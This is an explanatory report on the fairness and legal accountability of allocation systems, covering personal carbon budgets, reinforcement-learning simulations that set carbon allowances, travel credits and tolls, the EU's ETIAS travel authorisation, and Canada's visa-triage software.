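Trading would make outright refusals less necessary, because people who ran out could buy more. But it would also let the rich keep driving. For *Understanding the acceptance and design of personal CO2 budgets for mobility*, Stark and Marquart (2024) asked volunteers in Berlin to live within an imaginary budget of 12 kg for a week and then interviewed nine of them. The interviewees rated trading as the least fair option, since wealthy people could pay to avoid any change. They clearly preferred budgets adjusted to people's circumstances, but thought it would be hard to decide which circumstances should count and by how much.

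The preference for a system without trading came from nine people, mostly connected with a science park, and cannot be taken as the public's view. Without trading, a person whose budget is too small can only stop travelling, pay a penalty or appeal. The system that seemed fairest to the nine would therefore depend most on good decisions about individual need, which they thought would be difficult to make.

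Supporters reply that trading would move money from rich to poor. The British estimates of 2008 suggest that it would, and Kareinen (2025), in *Possibilities of personal carbon trading to tackle greenhouse gas emissions*, a dissertation that draws on the Lahti pilot, concludes that the scheme could be progressive, burdening richer people more. This answers the objection for low-income groups on average, but not for a poor family in a village without buses. In Lahti's surveys, 60–75% of respondents considered it unfair to place excessive burdens on rural households and families with children. Larger budgets for these groups would be a reasonable response if the authority could verify who qualified.

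Verification would require more personal data. The Lahti pilot did not need users' identities because little was at stake. The city warns that valuable rewards might be taxable, which would require it to collect more specific information and protect it better. Even in the voluntary pilot, the organisers felt that some residents were reluctant to trust the app with their data, despite a promise to follow European rules. Johnston (2022), in *The Viability of Personal Carbon Trading*, accepts that AI has made the scheme feasible but argues that its use of personal data makes it even less acceptable, particularly in the United States.

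British supporters had an answer to part of this objection before 2008. CarbonLimited's *Interim Recommendations* proposed using existing infrastructure and accredited public and private providers, so that the government would not need a central database. That would reduce the risk of one authority seeing everything, although a private firm can also misuse or lose its records of someone's journeys. Under this arrangement, a user with a wrong balance might not know whether to complain to the provider or the government.

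The simplest way to protect privacy may be to track less. Lahti's project manager suggested replacing the app with a card that people would use when buying fuel, much like the original British design. Metropolitics' *Personal Carbon Allowances for Travel* (2021) discusses a similar card for France, with democratically chosen criteria for sharing out the allowances. Such a card would not cover buses or electric cars, and drivers could borrow someone else's. But it would record litres of fuel instead of estimating journeys, and drivers could check a disputed balance against their receipts.

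## Simulated carbon markets in which a learning system sets the allowances

In Lahti, people chose the budgets and software only counted the trips, but some researchers have simulated carbon markets in which a learned system decides how many allowances each firm receives.

These systems use reinforcement learning. A program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score, called a reward. It then adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely, and repeats the process, often millions of times. Its designers specify how the score is calculated but not the right action for each situation. For example, the program might give more allowances to a steelworks and fewer to a cement plant, and do so more often if this raises the simulated economy's score.

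In some models, only the firms learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal, 2026) models a Canadian market in which firms earn credits by funding projects that cut or capture emissions. The government sets each firm's emission limit and the penalty for exceeding it, which was C$50 a tonne in 2022 and is due to reach C$170 in 2030. The simulated firms save money by learning when to invest and when to trade. A real firm could use such a program as it would a financial adviser, whereas a program that set the limits would be exercising public power.

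### A simulated government and five firms

*Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated carbon market in which a learning program sets the allowances. It adapts the AI Economist, an earlier simulator that used reinforcement learning to design taxes. The market has five firms and runs for ten simulated years.

The program that acts as the government can observe everything in the simulation: the map on which the firms operate, each firm's size and research capability, all bids and past prices, past excess emissions, and the number of allowances left. Each firm can observe only the market, its own data, the average emission level, and the part of the map around it.

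At the start of each period, the government program sets the share of the remaining allowances to release and a weight for each firm. A tenth of the released allowances goes to a green energy project, and the firms divide the rest according to their weights. If 1,000 allowances remain and the program releases 200, the project gets 20. With firm weights of 100, 50, 50, 25 and 25, the first firm gets 72 of the other 180 allowances and the last gets 18. The program can also set the penalty for excess emissions, but the researchers kept it constant in most experiments. A very high penalty discouraged production and trade, and emissions rose sharply under a very low one.

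The firms can then produce, invest in cleaner production, build the green energy project or trade allowances. Producing uses up allowances and earns coins, and larger firms earn more each time. Investing in cleaner production costs coins and lowers a firm's future emissions, though the benefit may arrive late, fade or fail to appear. Building the green energy project takes coins and labour, but it earns the firm allowances and reduces everyone's emissions. Each firm's reward depends on its income minus the cost of its labour. If a firm has emitted more than its allowances cover, the simulator deducts a penalty from its coins.

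The government program has a different score:

score = output × equality × e^(−c × excess emissions)

Output is the firms' total coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, and equals 1 when all firms have the same number of coins. The coefficient c determines how heavily excess emissions count. If c is 0.01, ten excess units reduce the score by about 9.5%, as much as a 9.5% fall in output would. If c is 0.001, the reduction is 1%.

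Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with rules that allocate allowances according to past emissions, emission intensity or firm size. The emission-intensity rule resembles the EU's use of benchmarks. They combined these rules with three timetables for the total number of allowances: a constant amount each year, a steady decrease, and a curve based on data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

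The learned policy scored higher than the fixed rules. Firms under it built far more green energy projects, produced more, and invested less in cleaner production. Total emissions were higher, but fewer of them exceeded the firms' allowances.

An environment ministry might consider that a poor result. It arose because the score penalises only emissions above the allowances, so the program gained nothing directly from reducing the rest. The comparison also favoured the learned policy, because the researchers trained it on the same score they used to judge it, whereas the fixed rules did not use that score.

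### The same data, two allocations

The weight given to equality matters just as much. Suppose two firms share 100 allowances and cannot trade. Firm A earns €3 from each allowance and firm B earns €1. Neither exceeds its allowances, so the score is simply output times equality. To make equality count for less, the government can raise it to a power w below 1:

score = output × equality^w

| Allowances for A and B | Output | Equality | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0.2 |
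|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 75 | €150 | 1.00 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 and 50 | €200 | 0.50 | 100 | 174 |
| 70 and 30 | €240 | 0.25 | 60 | 182 |
| 90 and 10 | €280 | 0.07 | 20 | 165 |

The best allocation gives firm A 25 allowances when w is 1, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, and 70 when w is 0.2. The firms, their data and the total number of allowances are the same in both cases.

With two firms, output times equality equals twice the poorer firm's income. A program that maximises this score therefore maximises the poorer firm's income, even if that means giving most of the allowances to the less productive firm. A legislature might want this, but it would probably want to debate it first. It might also ask why firms should have equal incomes, since the usual case for equality concerns people.

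More training cannot settle which weight is right, because the program takes the score as given. Whoever chooses w decides whether firm A gets 25 allowances or 70, so an agency that lets its programmers choose w has delegated a policy decision to them.

Trading would weaken the allocation's effect on output. If the two firms could trade freely, A would buy all of B's allowances, and output would be €300 whatever the initial allocation. The allocation would then determine only how the firms divided the money, but they would still argue about that.

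### Travel credits and road tolls

Researchers have also applied similar methods to roads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Pricing of Express Lanes* (2019) trained a program to set tolls for different objectives but left the effects on different groups of drivers to future work. In *Dynamic network congestion pricing based on deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Sato, Seo and Fuse tested learned congestion charges on a simulated road network and found that the charges worked well.

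Travel allowances can be set without a learning system. Yang, Zhang and Marsden (2025), in *A Pareto-Optimal Carbon Allowance Policy*, calculated the best cap from explicit equations. Their model has 10,000 identical commuters, who either drive on a road with a bottleneck or take public transport, which becomes less comfortable as it fills. Everyone receives the same number of allowances. Drivers use them up, and passengers can sell theirs.

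| Total allowances | Cut in emissions | Drivers | Price of an allowance | Gain per commuter per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,038 (no restriction) | 0% | 5,621 | $0 | $0 |
| 14,300 | 41% | 4,672 | $0.83 | $0.24 |
| 8,650 | 64% | 3,731 | $2.19 | $0 |
| 8,000 | 67% | 3,577 | $2.45 | –$0.08 |

A government that wants to maximize the benefit to commuters would choose a cap of 14,300 allowances, while one that wants the largest cut in emissions without making commuters worse off would choose 8,650. The looser cap gives the 10,000 commuters about $2,390 more in total per trip but allows 5,650 more units of emissions, so a government that prefers it values a unit of emissions at less than about 42 cents. Yang and colleagues present both caps and leave the choice to policymakers, which is more useful than giving a single "optimal" answer.

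The promise that nobody loses depends on all commuters being identical, which they never are in a real city. The strictest acceptable cap is 7,850 allowances if the authorities take six minutes to clear an accident from the road, and 9,600 if they take 36.

People's views on who should get more credits could inform the choice of rule. For *Acceptability of Tradable Mobility Credits in the Metropolitan Region of Amsterdam* (2026), Massot surveyed 803 people, who considered a scheme fairer if it gave more credits to those with poor access to transport. She also reports that nearly 70% of respondents preferred unequal allocations in a Munich study, *Who Gets What* (2025) by Hamm, Álvarez-Ossorio Martínez and colleagues, although an earlier Dutch study found that people preferred equal shares to shares based on income. An Amsterdam experiment described in the AMS Institute's *Are you a sustainable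 traveler* (2026) bases credits on distance, available transport and household composition.

These preferences somewhat support a system that takes more circumstances into account. But the respondents in Amsterdam were judging written criteria, which a learned system lacks.

### Real firms, gaming and retraining

Wang and colleagues chose their simulator's parameters from basic economic principles, without empirical data. They acknowledge that it lacks a realistic model of how firms invest in cutting emissions, and they do not endorse using learned policies in actual policymaking. The simulated firms also pursue their rewards far more consistently than real firms do. The simulator would not easily represent mistakes like those of the two Swedish paper companies that forgot to surrender allowances they already had.

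A small trial with real people shows how much participants' behaviour can matter. Brands, Verhoef and Knockaert (2021), in *Pcoins for parking*, gave 65 employees of a Dutch motoring organisation tradable parking permits in 2019–20. An algorithm raised the price when participants held and used more permits than the target of about 80% of their normal parking. Those who traded actively parked about 15% less. Many others ignored the market, and the app bought permits for them automatically when they parked, which pushed up the price. On average, participants parked as often when they needed permits as when they didn't.

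Two participants also found a way to manipulate the price, because part of the algorithm was missing when the trial began. The researchers corrected the algorithm and reset the price. Companies with millions of euros at stake would presumably look harder for such gaps than these 65 office workers, who found one within weeks.

In Wang and colleagues' market, the government program sees the simulated firms' true data, so the firms can adapt to its policy but cannot misreport their data. A real regulator depends on what firms report. If a learned system gave more allowances to firms with high research capability, a firm could rename part of its engineering department a research laboratory. A published formula can encourage similar tricks, but officials can at least see which figures are worth inflating and check those first.

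Retraining could also change the results. Wang and colleagues report that their policies became stable after training on 400 million samples, but another run starting from different random parameters might not give each firm the same share. If two firms are identical, giving one 60 allowances and the other 40 produces the same score as the reverse, so the score does not favor either split. A firm might therefore lose a third of its allowances after a software update, even though neither the firm nor the law had changed.

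### What a firm could be told

Suppose a cement works received 18 allowances and its rival received 72. Under the EU's published formula, the cement works could trace the difference to output, the benchmark or another factor. If a learning system had set the allowances, the simplest honest explanation would be that this division had the highest expected score. That might justify the allocation as a whole, but it would give the cement works nothing to dispute about its own case.

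The authority could provide more detail by rerunning the program with different data. A rerun might show that the cement works would have received 40 allowances with its rival's research capability. The firm would then know what had influenced the result, but not why research capability should matter. The explanation might even make the decision easier to challenge. The simulated government also receives firms' bids as input, so a rerun could show that the cement works had lost allowances because of how it traded, which a court might consider irrelevant.

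The authority would also need legal grounds for the difference. A statute could require it to maximise the score. The firm could then argue that the program had failed to do so. Neither side could easily prove its case, because a simulation can show that a learned policy beats a few alternatives, but not that it is the best possible one.

Correcting an error would be difficult too. In the earlier example of ten firms under a cap, correcting one firm's claim reduced the others' shares by the same amount. After the same correction, a learned system might give one competitor more allowances and take many from another. A tribunal could order a rerun, but it would have trouble predicting which firms would lose allowances.

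### Letting the system only propose a rule

Supporters of learned allocation have a good reply to these objections, which is that the system could propose a rule for a legislature to debate, amend and publish. Ordinary software would then apply the rule. Legislators would answer for the choice of score, and a firm could check its own allocation. The simulator would aid policymaking, much like the economic models governments already use.

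This would solve most of the problem, provided that the proposal was an actual rule. A neural network with thousands of parameters would still be incomprehensible after a parliament published it. Someone would have to turn the learned policy into a short formula and test that formula against the existing rules, because simplifying the policy might remove some of its advantage. Wang and colleagues attribute that advantage to the program's ability to use more information and tailor allocations to individual firms.

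Legislators would also need to know which score produced the winning proposal and how other weightings would change the result, as in the table for firms A and B. Otherwise they might approve a formula without noticing that it gave more weight to equal incomes among firms than to output.

A fixed formula is less suitable for a motorway toll that has to change every few minutes. A legislature could set the purpose and the maximum toll, and leave the adjustments to software. The software need not be a learned system either. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a scheme in which drivers bid for priority lanes with tokens they cannot buy or sell.

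Suppose four drivers bid 9, 7, 5 and 2 tokens for two places. In one version of the scheme, the two highest bidders each pay the lowest winning bid, 7 tokens. The system then redistributes the 14 tokens, which would give each driver 3.5 if it divided them equally. The driver who bid 5 can see why she lost, and she has more tokens for the next day. Like compulsory carbon budgets, the scheme would still need an official who could make exceptions for emergencies.

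## ETIAS: automated travel authorisation for the Schengen area

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned permit for people who can visit Europe without a visa, including citizens of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It will apply in 30 countries, most of them in the Schengen area, where travellers cross internal borders without routine passport checks. Like most travel permits, ETIAS has no cap on the number issued.

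*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) created ETIAS. Under the regulation, a computer may approve an application on its own, but only an official may refuse one. The EU has postponed the launch several times, so nobody has yet applied.

### From the form to an automatic approval

Suppose a Canadian nurse wants to spend two weeks in France. Under the law as amended in 2019, she must fill in an online form with her name, date and place of birth, sex, nationality, parents' first names, passport details, home address, level of education and type of job. She must also declare any convictions for listed crimes in the past ten years (twenty for terrorism), any stay in a war zone, and any order to leave certain countries. The system also records her device's IP address.

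The central system then compares these data with EU databases, police data held by Europol (the EU's police agency) and two Interpol databases. It runs 13 checks, including for a report that her passport is stolen, an alert banning her from entry, an arrest warrant, an earlier visa refusal or a record of overstaying. It also searches a watchlist and applies screening rules. Any match is a hit, which stops automatic approval.

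If there is no hit, the system must issue the authorisation, and it emails her the result. The legislators expected most applicants to have an answer within minutes. A border guard can still refuse her entry despite the authorisation.

The watchlist covers people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes, and people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit them. Europol and the member states add the entries. An entry can consist of a single item, such as a surname, a phone number or an internet address. If the police listed the address of a hotel's wifi network because a suspect had used it, every guest who applied over that network could produce a hit. To limit such hits, Europol or the member state must estimate, before adding an entry, how many more applications officials would have to handle because of it. It must also review its entries at least once a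 year.

### What officials do with a hit

Suppose Spain has banned a woman with the same name as the nurse, and the system reports a hit. Staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, have 12 hours to check whether the two are the same person. If the birth dates and passports differ, they delete the hit and the system issues the nurse's authorisation, with a delay of half a day at most.

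If the staff confirm the match or remain unsure, the application goes to an ETIAS National Unit, an office that each member state designates. The nurse is travelling to France, but Spain would decide because it entered the alert. The country of first intended stay handles the case only if no member state supplied the data behind the hit. Spain is well placed to check the evidence because it knows why it banned the other woman, but the nurse may have to deal with a country she never planned to visit.

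The national unit normally has 96 hours to decide after the application is submitted. It can ask the nurse for documents, which she must supply within 10 days, and then has another 96 hours. As a last resort it may interview her, though the legislators expected fewer than one applicant in a thousand to be interviewed.

For most hits, the official must assess the risk and may grant or refuse the authorisation. But the official must refuse if the Schengen Information System, the EU's main police and border database, lists the passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or contains an alert banning the applicant from entry. In these cases the ban on automatic refusals protects the nurse against mistaken identity, but not against an alert that correctly names her and should never have been issued, because the official cannot ignore it.

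An objection from another member state can also force a refusal. If data from Portugal had triggered a second hit, Portugal would have 60 hours to give an opinion. Spain would have to refuse the application if that opinion was negative, and a failure to reply would count as consent. Europol's opinion is not binding, but an official who approves an application against it must record the reasons.

If the official has doubts but too little evidence to refuse an application, she can approve it and recommend a closer check at the border. She can also record that a hit was false, so that border guards do not hold it against the traveller. ETIAS also makes an exception for urgent cases, which Lahti's carbon budgets did not. Any member state can admit someone to its own territory for humanitarian reasons, even after a refusal. If the nurse's father were dying in Lyon, France could let her come for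 up to 90 days.

### How Frontex turns statistics into risk indicators

A database check searches for a particular person or passport, while the screening rules pick out people who resemble a group that the authorities consider risky. The ETIAS regulation calls these rules "an algorithm enabling profiling". An indicator might, for example, select men aged 20 to 29 with a certain nationality who live in a certain city and have no higher education.

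The European Commission first defines the risks to security, migration control and public health, using statistics on overstaying and refusals, evidence from member states, and reports of disease outbreaks. It then specifies particular risks and reviews them at least every six months. Frontex's central unit turns these particular risks into indicators by combining age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and type of job. The unit must first consult a screening board of representatives from the national units, Frontex and Europol, but does not have to follow the board's advice.

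One source of evidence for ETIAS's indicators is its own refusal rate, so an indicator could appear to confirm itself. Suppose officials refuse 2% of applicants from one city and 0.5% from elsewhere, mainly because an indicator sends them so many of that city's applications. The higher refusal rate would appear to justify the indicator. Data on overstaying are better evidence because they record what visitors did, but they cannot show whether refused applicants would have gone home on time.

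The law forbids indicators based solely on sex or age. It also forbids indicators based on information that reveals, among other things, a person's race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinions, disability or sexual orientation. It allows nationality and city of residence, although both can reveal ethnic origin indirectly.

The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, an independent advisory body, gives nationality and place of residence as examples of prohibited indicators in its guidance on discrimination, according to *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, a critical account by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch. As an example, the board warned that an indicator for Detroit, where about 80% of residents are Black, would affect mostly Black travellers even though the form does not ask about race.

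This is hard to reconcile with a regulation that expressly permits both kinds of data. Perhaps Frontex may combine them, provided that the combination does not serve as a proxy for ethnic origin. Testing this would be difficult because ETIAS collects no data on race to compare with the hits. Frontex could use census figures for a city, but the residents who travel to Europe may differ from those who stay at home.

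### The passenger-data ruling and self-learning criteria

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar system for air passengers (case C-817/19). Airlines give passengers' booking data to the authorities, and software compares it with databases and risk criteria. According to Statewatch, the Court excluded the use of AI to identify risk criteria because a lack of transparency could deprive people of an effective remedy. The ruling matters most for self-learning systems, which can change their criteria or the weight of each one without a human decision.

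The case concerned a different law, but ETIAS applicants need an effective remedy too. If an indicator selects young men from a particular city, a judge can read it and ask for the figures on overstaying that support it. With a self-learning system, the criteria in force on the day of the refusal might no longer exist by the time of the appeal. The official handling the case must assess each applicant individually, which would also be difficult if she did not know why the software had selected this one.

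The ruling probably still permits statistical analysis. An analyst could use machine learning to find a correlation between a type of job and overstaying, and Frontex could then write a fixed indicator and submit it to the boards for advice. It is less clear whether the ruling permits a trained model that no longer changes. Such a model is not self-learning once in use, but if nobody can explain its results, much of the Court's reasoning would still apply.

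Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency that builds and runs the EU's border databases, has announced that ETIAS may use AI. The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula has warned that "all options are open". Statewatch also interprets a report by the agency to mean that AI tools alone could identify someone as a risk, though under the current regulation an official would still have to make any refusal. The EU's AI Act offers little immediate help, since Statewatch notes that, until at least the end of 2030, it exempts EU information systems in operation before 2 August 2027.

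### One million applications

Even an accurate system would produce mostly false hits when looking for something rare. Suppose a million people apply, 100 of them are dangerous, and the software selects 90% of the dangerous applicants and 1% of the others. It would select 90 dangerous applicants and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one hit in a hundred would be right.

| Dangerous applicants per million | Share detected | False-hit rate | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
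|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

In the first row, the software classifies 99% of all applicants correctly, so its makers could truthfully call it 99% accurate. Detecting more of the real cases barely changes the share of hits that are correct, but reducing the false-hit rate raises it a good deal. The last row would apply to a more common problem, such as overstaying. If one visitor in a hundred overstayed, nearly half the hits would be correct. Profiling is therefore easier to defend for predicting overstays than for finding terrorists.

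The central unit's identity check would remove few of these false hits. It works well when two people share a name, but an applicant flagged by a risk indicator really is 27 and really does live in the city concerned. Most such cases would go on to a national unit, where the official might have little information beyond the data that produced the hit. The official can ask for more, such as the applicant's exact job title and employer, but that takes time.

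If the officials correctly approved 99% of the harmless applicants in the first row, they would still refuse about 100 of them. Since they could refuse at most 90 dangerous people, more than half of all refusals would be wrong, and that share would be higher if officials tended to trust the software. The ten dangerous applicants whom the software missed would receive their authorisations automatically.

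### Five bodies and their mistakes

Responsibility for a wrong refusal depends on where the mistake occurred. Apart from the Commission, which defines the risks, five bodies share the work.

| Body | Main responsibility | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Frontex | Automated processing, the central unit and the screening rules | An indicator that singles out an ethnic group |
| eu-LISA | Building, hosting and maintaining the system | Code that applies the wrong age range |
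| Europol | Its own watchlist entries and its opinions on applications | An outdated entry about a former suspect |
| The state that entered the data | The accuracy of its entries and its opinions on applications | An entry ban that it should have deleted |
| The state that decides | The individual assessment and the final decision | A refusal that ignores the applicant's documents |

In the nurse's case, Spain both entered the alert and decided the application. If a risk indicator had produced the hit instead, France would have decided the application. The indicator would have come from Frontex and depended on the Commission's statistics. She would have had to appeal against France's decision even if the indicator was wrong. A French court could reasonably ask why the official relied on the indicator, but could not order Frontex to rewrite it for other applicants.

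The ETIAS regulation avoids the problem in Pintarich, where a computer-generated letter turned out not to record a decision. A national unit issues every ETIAS refusal, and the file must identify the staff member who assessed the risk. The law therefore needs no attribution clause for refusals.

Anyone who suffers damage, including non-material harm such as distress, because a member state or eu-LISA broke the ETIAS rules can claim compensation from it. The state or agency can avoid paying by proving that it was not responsible, which is fairer than expecting a traveller to find the fault in software they cannot inspect. The provision gives no separate right to compensation from Frontex or Europol. Although Frontex is responsible for the screening rules, a claim against it would depend on general data-protection law.

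### What a refused traveller learns and can do

The refusal email names the national unit, states the legal ground for the decision and explains how to appeal and by when. The grounds are broad, so the nurse might read that she "poses an illegal immigration risk" without learning which record or indicator led to that conclusion. Officials must write fuller reasons in her file, but the regulation does not require them to include those reasons in the email. If another state's objection forced the refusal, the file will contain that state's opinion, but the deciding state need not add its own reasons.

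In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor announced guidance from the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board on protecting the rights of ETIAS applicants. *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the guidance calls for clear reasons, access to the file, and transparency when a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. National authorities and EU agencies were studying it at the end of 2025. Appeals would be far more useful if they followed it, but the board cannot compel them to.

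The nurse would have to appeal in Spain under Spanish law. The regulation guarantees an appeal but leaves the procedure to each state and does not specify whether the reviewer must be able to grant the authorisation. One state might offer merits review and another only judicial review. Two applicants with identical circumstances could therefore have different remedies because different states had entered the data that produced their hits.

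She could also apply again, paying another fee. The earlier refusal must not lead automatically to a second one, and officials must consider all the available information. But the refusal would produce a hit, so she could no longer expect automatic approval. The system normally keeps a refused applicant's file for five years.

Correcting the underlying data may be more effective. If the authorities delete the record that led to the refusal, the system must delete her application file within seven days, and that record will no longer produce a hit on later applications. For errors in ETIAS itself, she can write to the central unit or the national unit, which must reply within 30 days. If the unit disagrees, it must explain why in writing, and she can challenge that decision. This procedure does not cover mistakes in the Schengen Information System or an Interpol database, so she would have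 to get those corrected there.

Even a successful correction could take a day to appear in airlines' checks. Before boarding, airlines will check whether each passenger has a valid authorisation and receive only "OK" or "NOT OK". The answer comes from a separate copy of the data that is updated daily, so an airline might still receive "NOT OK" in the afternoon for a passenger who was authorised that morning.

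### Critics and the official replies

The Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains, which brought the passenger-data case, has also challenged Belgium's law implementing ETIAS. The case was pending before the Court of Justice when Statewatch wrote about it in 2026. It concerns the broad meaning of a security risk, which includes threats to public order, internal security or a member state's international relations. The Court must decide whether the law respects the principle that authorities may use personal data only for specific and legitimate purposes. Catherine Forget, the organisation's lawyer, called the notion of risk "very badly defined". If she is right, a better refusal notice would help travellers only a little, because they cannot easily disprove a vaguely defined risk.

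Some of the criticism comes from within the EU's institutions. In a March 2026 report, Frontex complained that many data-protection questions remained legally uncertain. The Commission had still not issued guidance that was due in 2024. Frontex also warned of a growing risk that the system's data-protection impact assessment would not be ready. The Commission did not reply when Statewatch asked about the missing guidance.

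The main official defence of ETIAS is in the regulation's preamble, where the legislators argued that officials would examine every hit, that applicants would have to give no more information than for a visa, and that border guards would know when an earlier hit had been false. This is a good answer to the fear that a computer will refuse people, but it does not address vague criteria or uninformative notices.

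The EU will also publish figures on refusals by nationality and the grounds for them, so outsiders may notice if officials refuse one country's citizens unusually often. The regulation does not require figures on appeals. Without them, the public could not tell whether a low refusal rate meant that the system worked well or that wrongly refused travellers had given up.

### A launch without a date

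The EU originally planned to start ETIAS in 2021, according to *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. After several postponements, the target became the last quarter of 2026. That target depended on the Entry/Exit System, a new database that replaces passport stamps with electronic records, fingerprints and facial images. The database caused long queues at airports, and in July 2026 eu-LISA acknowledged that ETIAS could not start by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Points Guy's *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system until 2027*.

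In August the press expected a revised timetable in September, according to *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026). By 19 October the Commission had still not announced a date, and its website no longer mentioned the last quarter of 2026, according to UNIAN. Since the Commission had promised several months' notice, a start by December 2026 was no longer realistic. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that Frontex and a travel-industry association had already found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers.

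Applying for an authorisation will be optional for the first six months after ETIAS starts. For at least another six months, border guards will admit people without one on their first trip, provided they meet the other entry conditions. If ETIAS started on 1 July 2027, for example, this leniency would last until at least the end of June 2028. Frontex could use the first year to measure how many hits are false, before most mistakes could stop someone from travelling. It would learn less about appeals, because travellers who could still enter without an authorisation would have little reason to contest a refusal.

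## Visa sorting in Canada and the United Kingdom: what courts could review

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. As in the EU's plans for ETIAS, only an official may refuse an application. But the Canadian software can approve only an applicant's eligibility, and an officer makes every final decision. Refused applicants for several kinds of permit have challenged IRCC's software in court, with little success. In the UK, a campaign group challenged a similar sorting tool as a whole, and the government withdrew it before a judge ruled.

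### How Canada sorts visitor-visa applications

An application for a visitor visa raises two questions, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility covers the conditions of the visa, including whether the visitor will leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers matters such as security, health and criminal convictions.

In 2018 IRCC began to automate part of the eligibility assessment for online applications from China and India. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, described how the system worked, partly from interviews with officials. Of the 198 people she contacted, 89% did not agree to an interview.

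The system first applies rules that experienced officers wrote. These send a file straight to an officer if it shows signs of trouble, such as a criminal record, or contains documents that need checking, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. The remaining files go through a second set of rules, which a machine-learning program derived from applications that officers approved between 2015 and 2017.

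The second set sorts files into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest cases, such as a returning visitor with a good travel record. The software approves eligibility for these files, and no officer needs to review it. An officer decides eligibility in tiers 2 and 3, which hold files of medium and high complexity. In every tier, an officer assesses admissibility and makes the final decision.

The main benefit is speed. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system cut the time needed to assess the eligibility of simple files by 87%. In January 2022, IRCC extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

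A program derived the second set of rules from data, but the system cannot change them by itself. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes them as if–then rules that lawyers, policy staff and officers review before use. A judge could read such a rule, as with a fixed ETIAS indicator, but IRCC keeps the rules secret from applicants to prevent fraud. That is a fair reason to hide a rule about bank balances, since applicants could borrow money for a week to satisfy it, but a weaker reason to hide a rule about past travel, which is hard to fake.

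During the pilot, IRCC gave 10% of tier 1 files each day to officers who did not know that the software had already approved them. Nalbandian reports that, up to February 2020, the officers agreed with the software 99% of the time. At that rate, if officers rechecked 1,000 of 10,000 tier 1 files, they would disagree with the software on 10, and the recheck would miss about 90 similar approvals among the other 9,000. An officer could still overturn some of these at the final stage.

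This check finds people whom the software approved too easily, but not those it wrongly treated as complex, who are the ones with a grievance. They wait longer, and an officer who knows that a file did not count as routine may read it more sceptically. IRCC maintains that sorting does not influence decisions, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for a similar work-permit tool includes safeguards against this risk. The training data are also a concern, because if officers used to be unduly suspicious of a group, few of its members would appear among the approvals, and the software would seldom treat them as routine.

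A director general approved the officers' rules and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued. This internal arrangement resembles an Australian attribution clause, but it covers only approvals, which applicants have no reason to contest. IRCC does not treat placing a file in tier 3 as a decision, so nobody has to give reasons for it.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

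Canada's federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. In *The Computer Says So*, a comparison of immigration software in three countries, Schwarzmann (2024) calls the directive the world's first mandatory one on the public sector's use of automated decision-making tools.

Before a department uses a system covered by the Directive, it must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment. This is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system on one of four levels. The table gives the main consequences of each level under the version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in 2024.

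| Level | Expected impact | Explanation | Final decision without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | General information about common results | Allowed |
| 2 | Moderate, probably reversible | On request after a refusal | Allowed |
| 3 | High, difficult to reverse | With every refusal | Not allowed |
| 4 | Very high, irreversible | With every refusal | Not allowed |

From level 2 upwards, the department must also tell applicants in advance, in plain language, that it uses an automated system. At every level, it must tell applicants about any recourse they have against the decision.

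A department that scores at least 80% on the mitigation questions can deduct 15% from its risk score. A raw score of 55% falls in level 3, but the deduction brings it below 50% and into level 2. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but this deduction removes the requirement that a person make the final decision, which is one of the most important precautions.

The visa tool is at level 2, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a member of parliament, so the Directive would allow software to refuse visitor visas. IRCC's own policy, which is easier to change than a law, prevents this. Schwarzmann describes the policy as a ban on automated refusals and on models whose logic nobody can explain.

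The rating is also open to dispute. Nalbandian points out that a refusal can be very harmful for someone who wants to visit a dying relative, even though the harm may look moderate and reversible because a refused visitor can apply again. The questionnaire rates the system as a whole, so the rating is no higher for the applicants with the most to lose.

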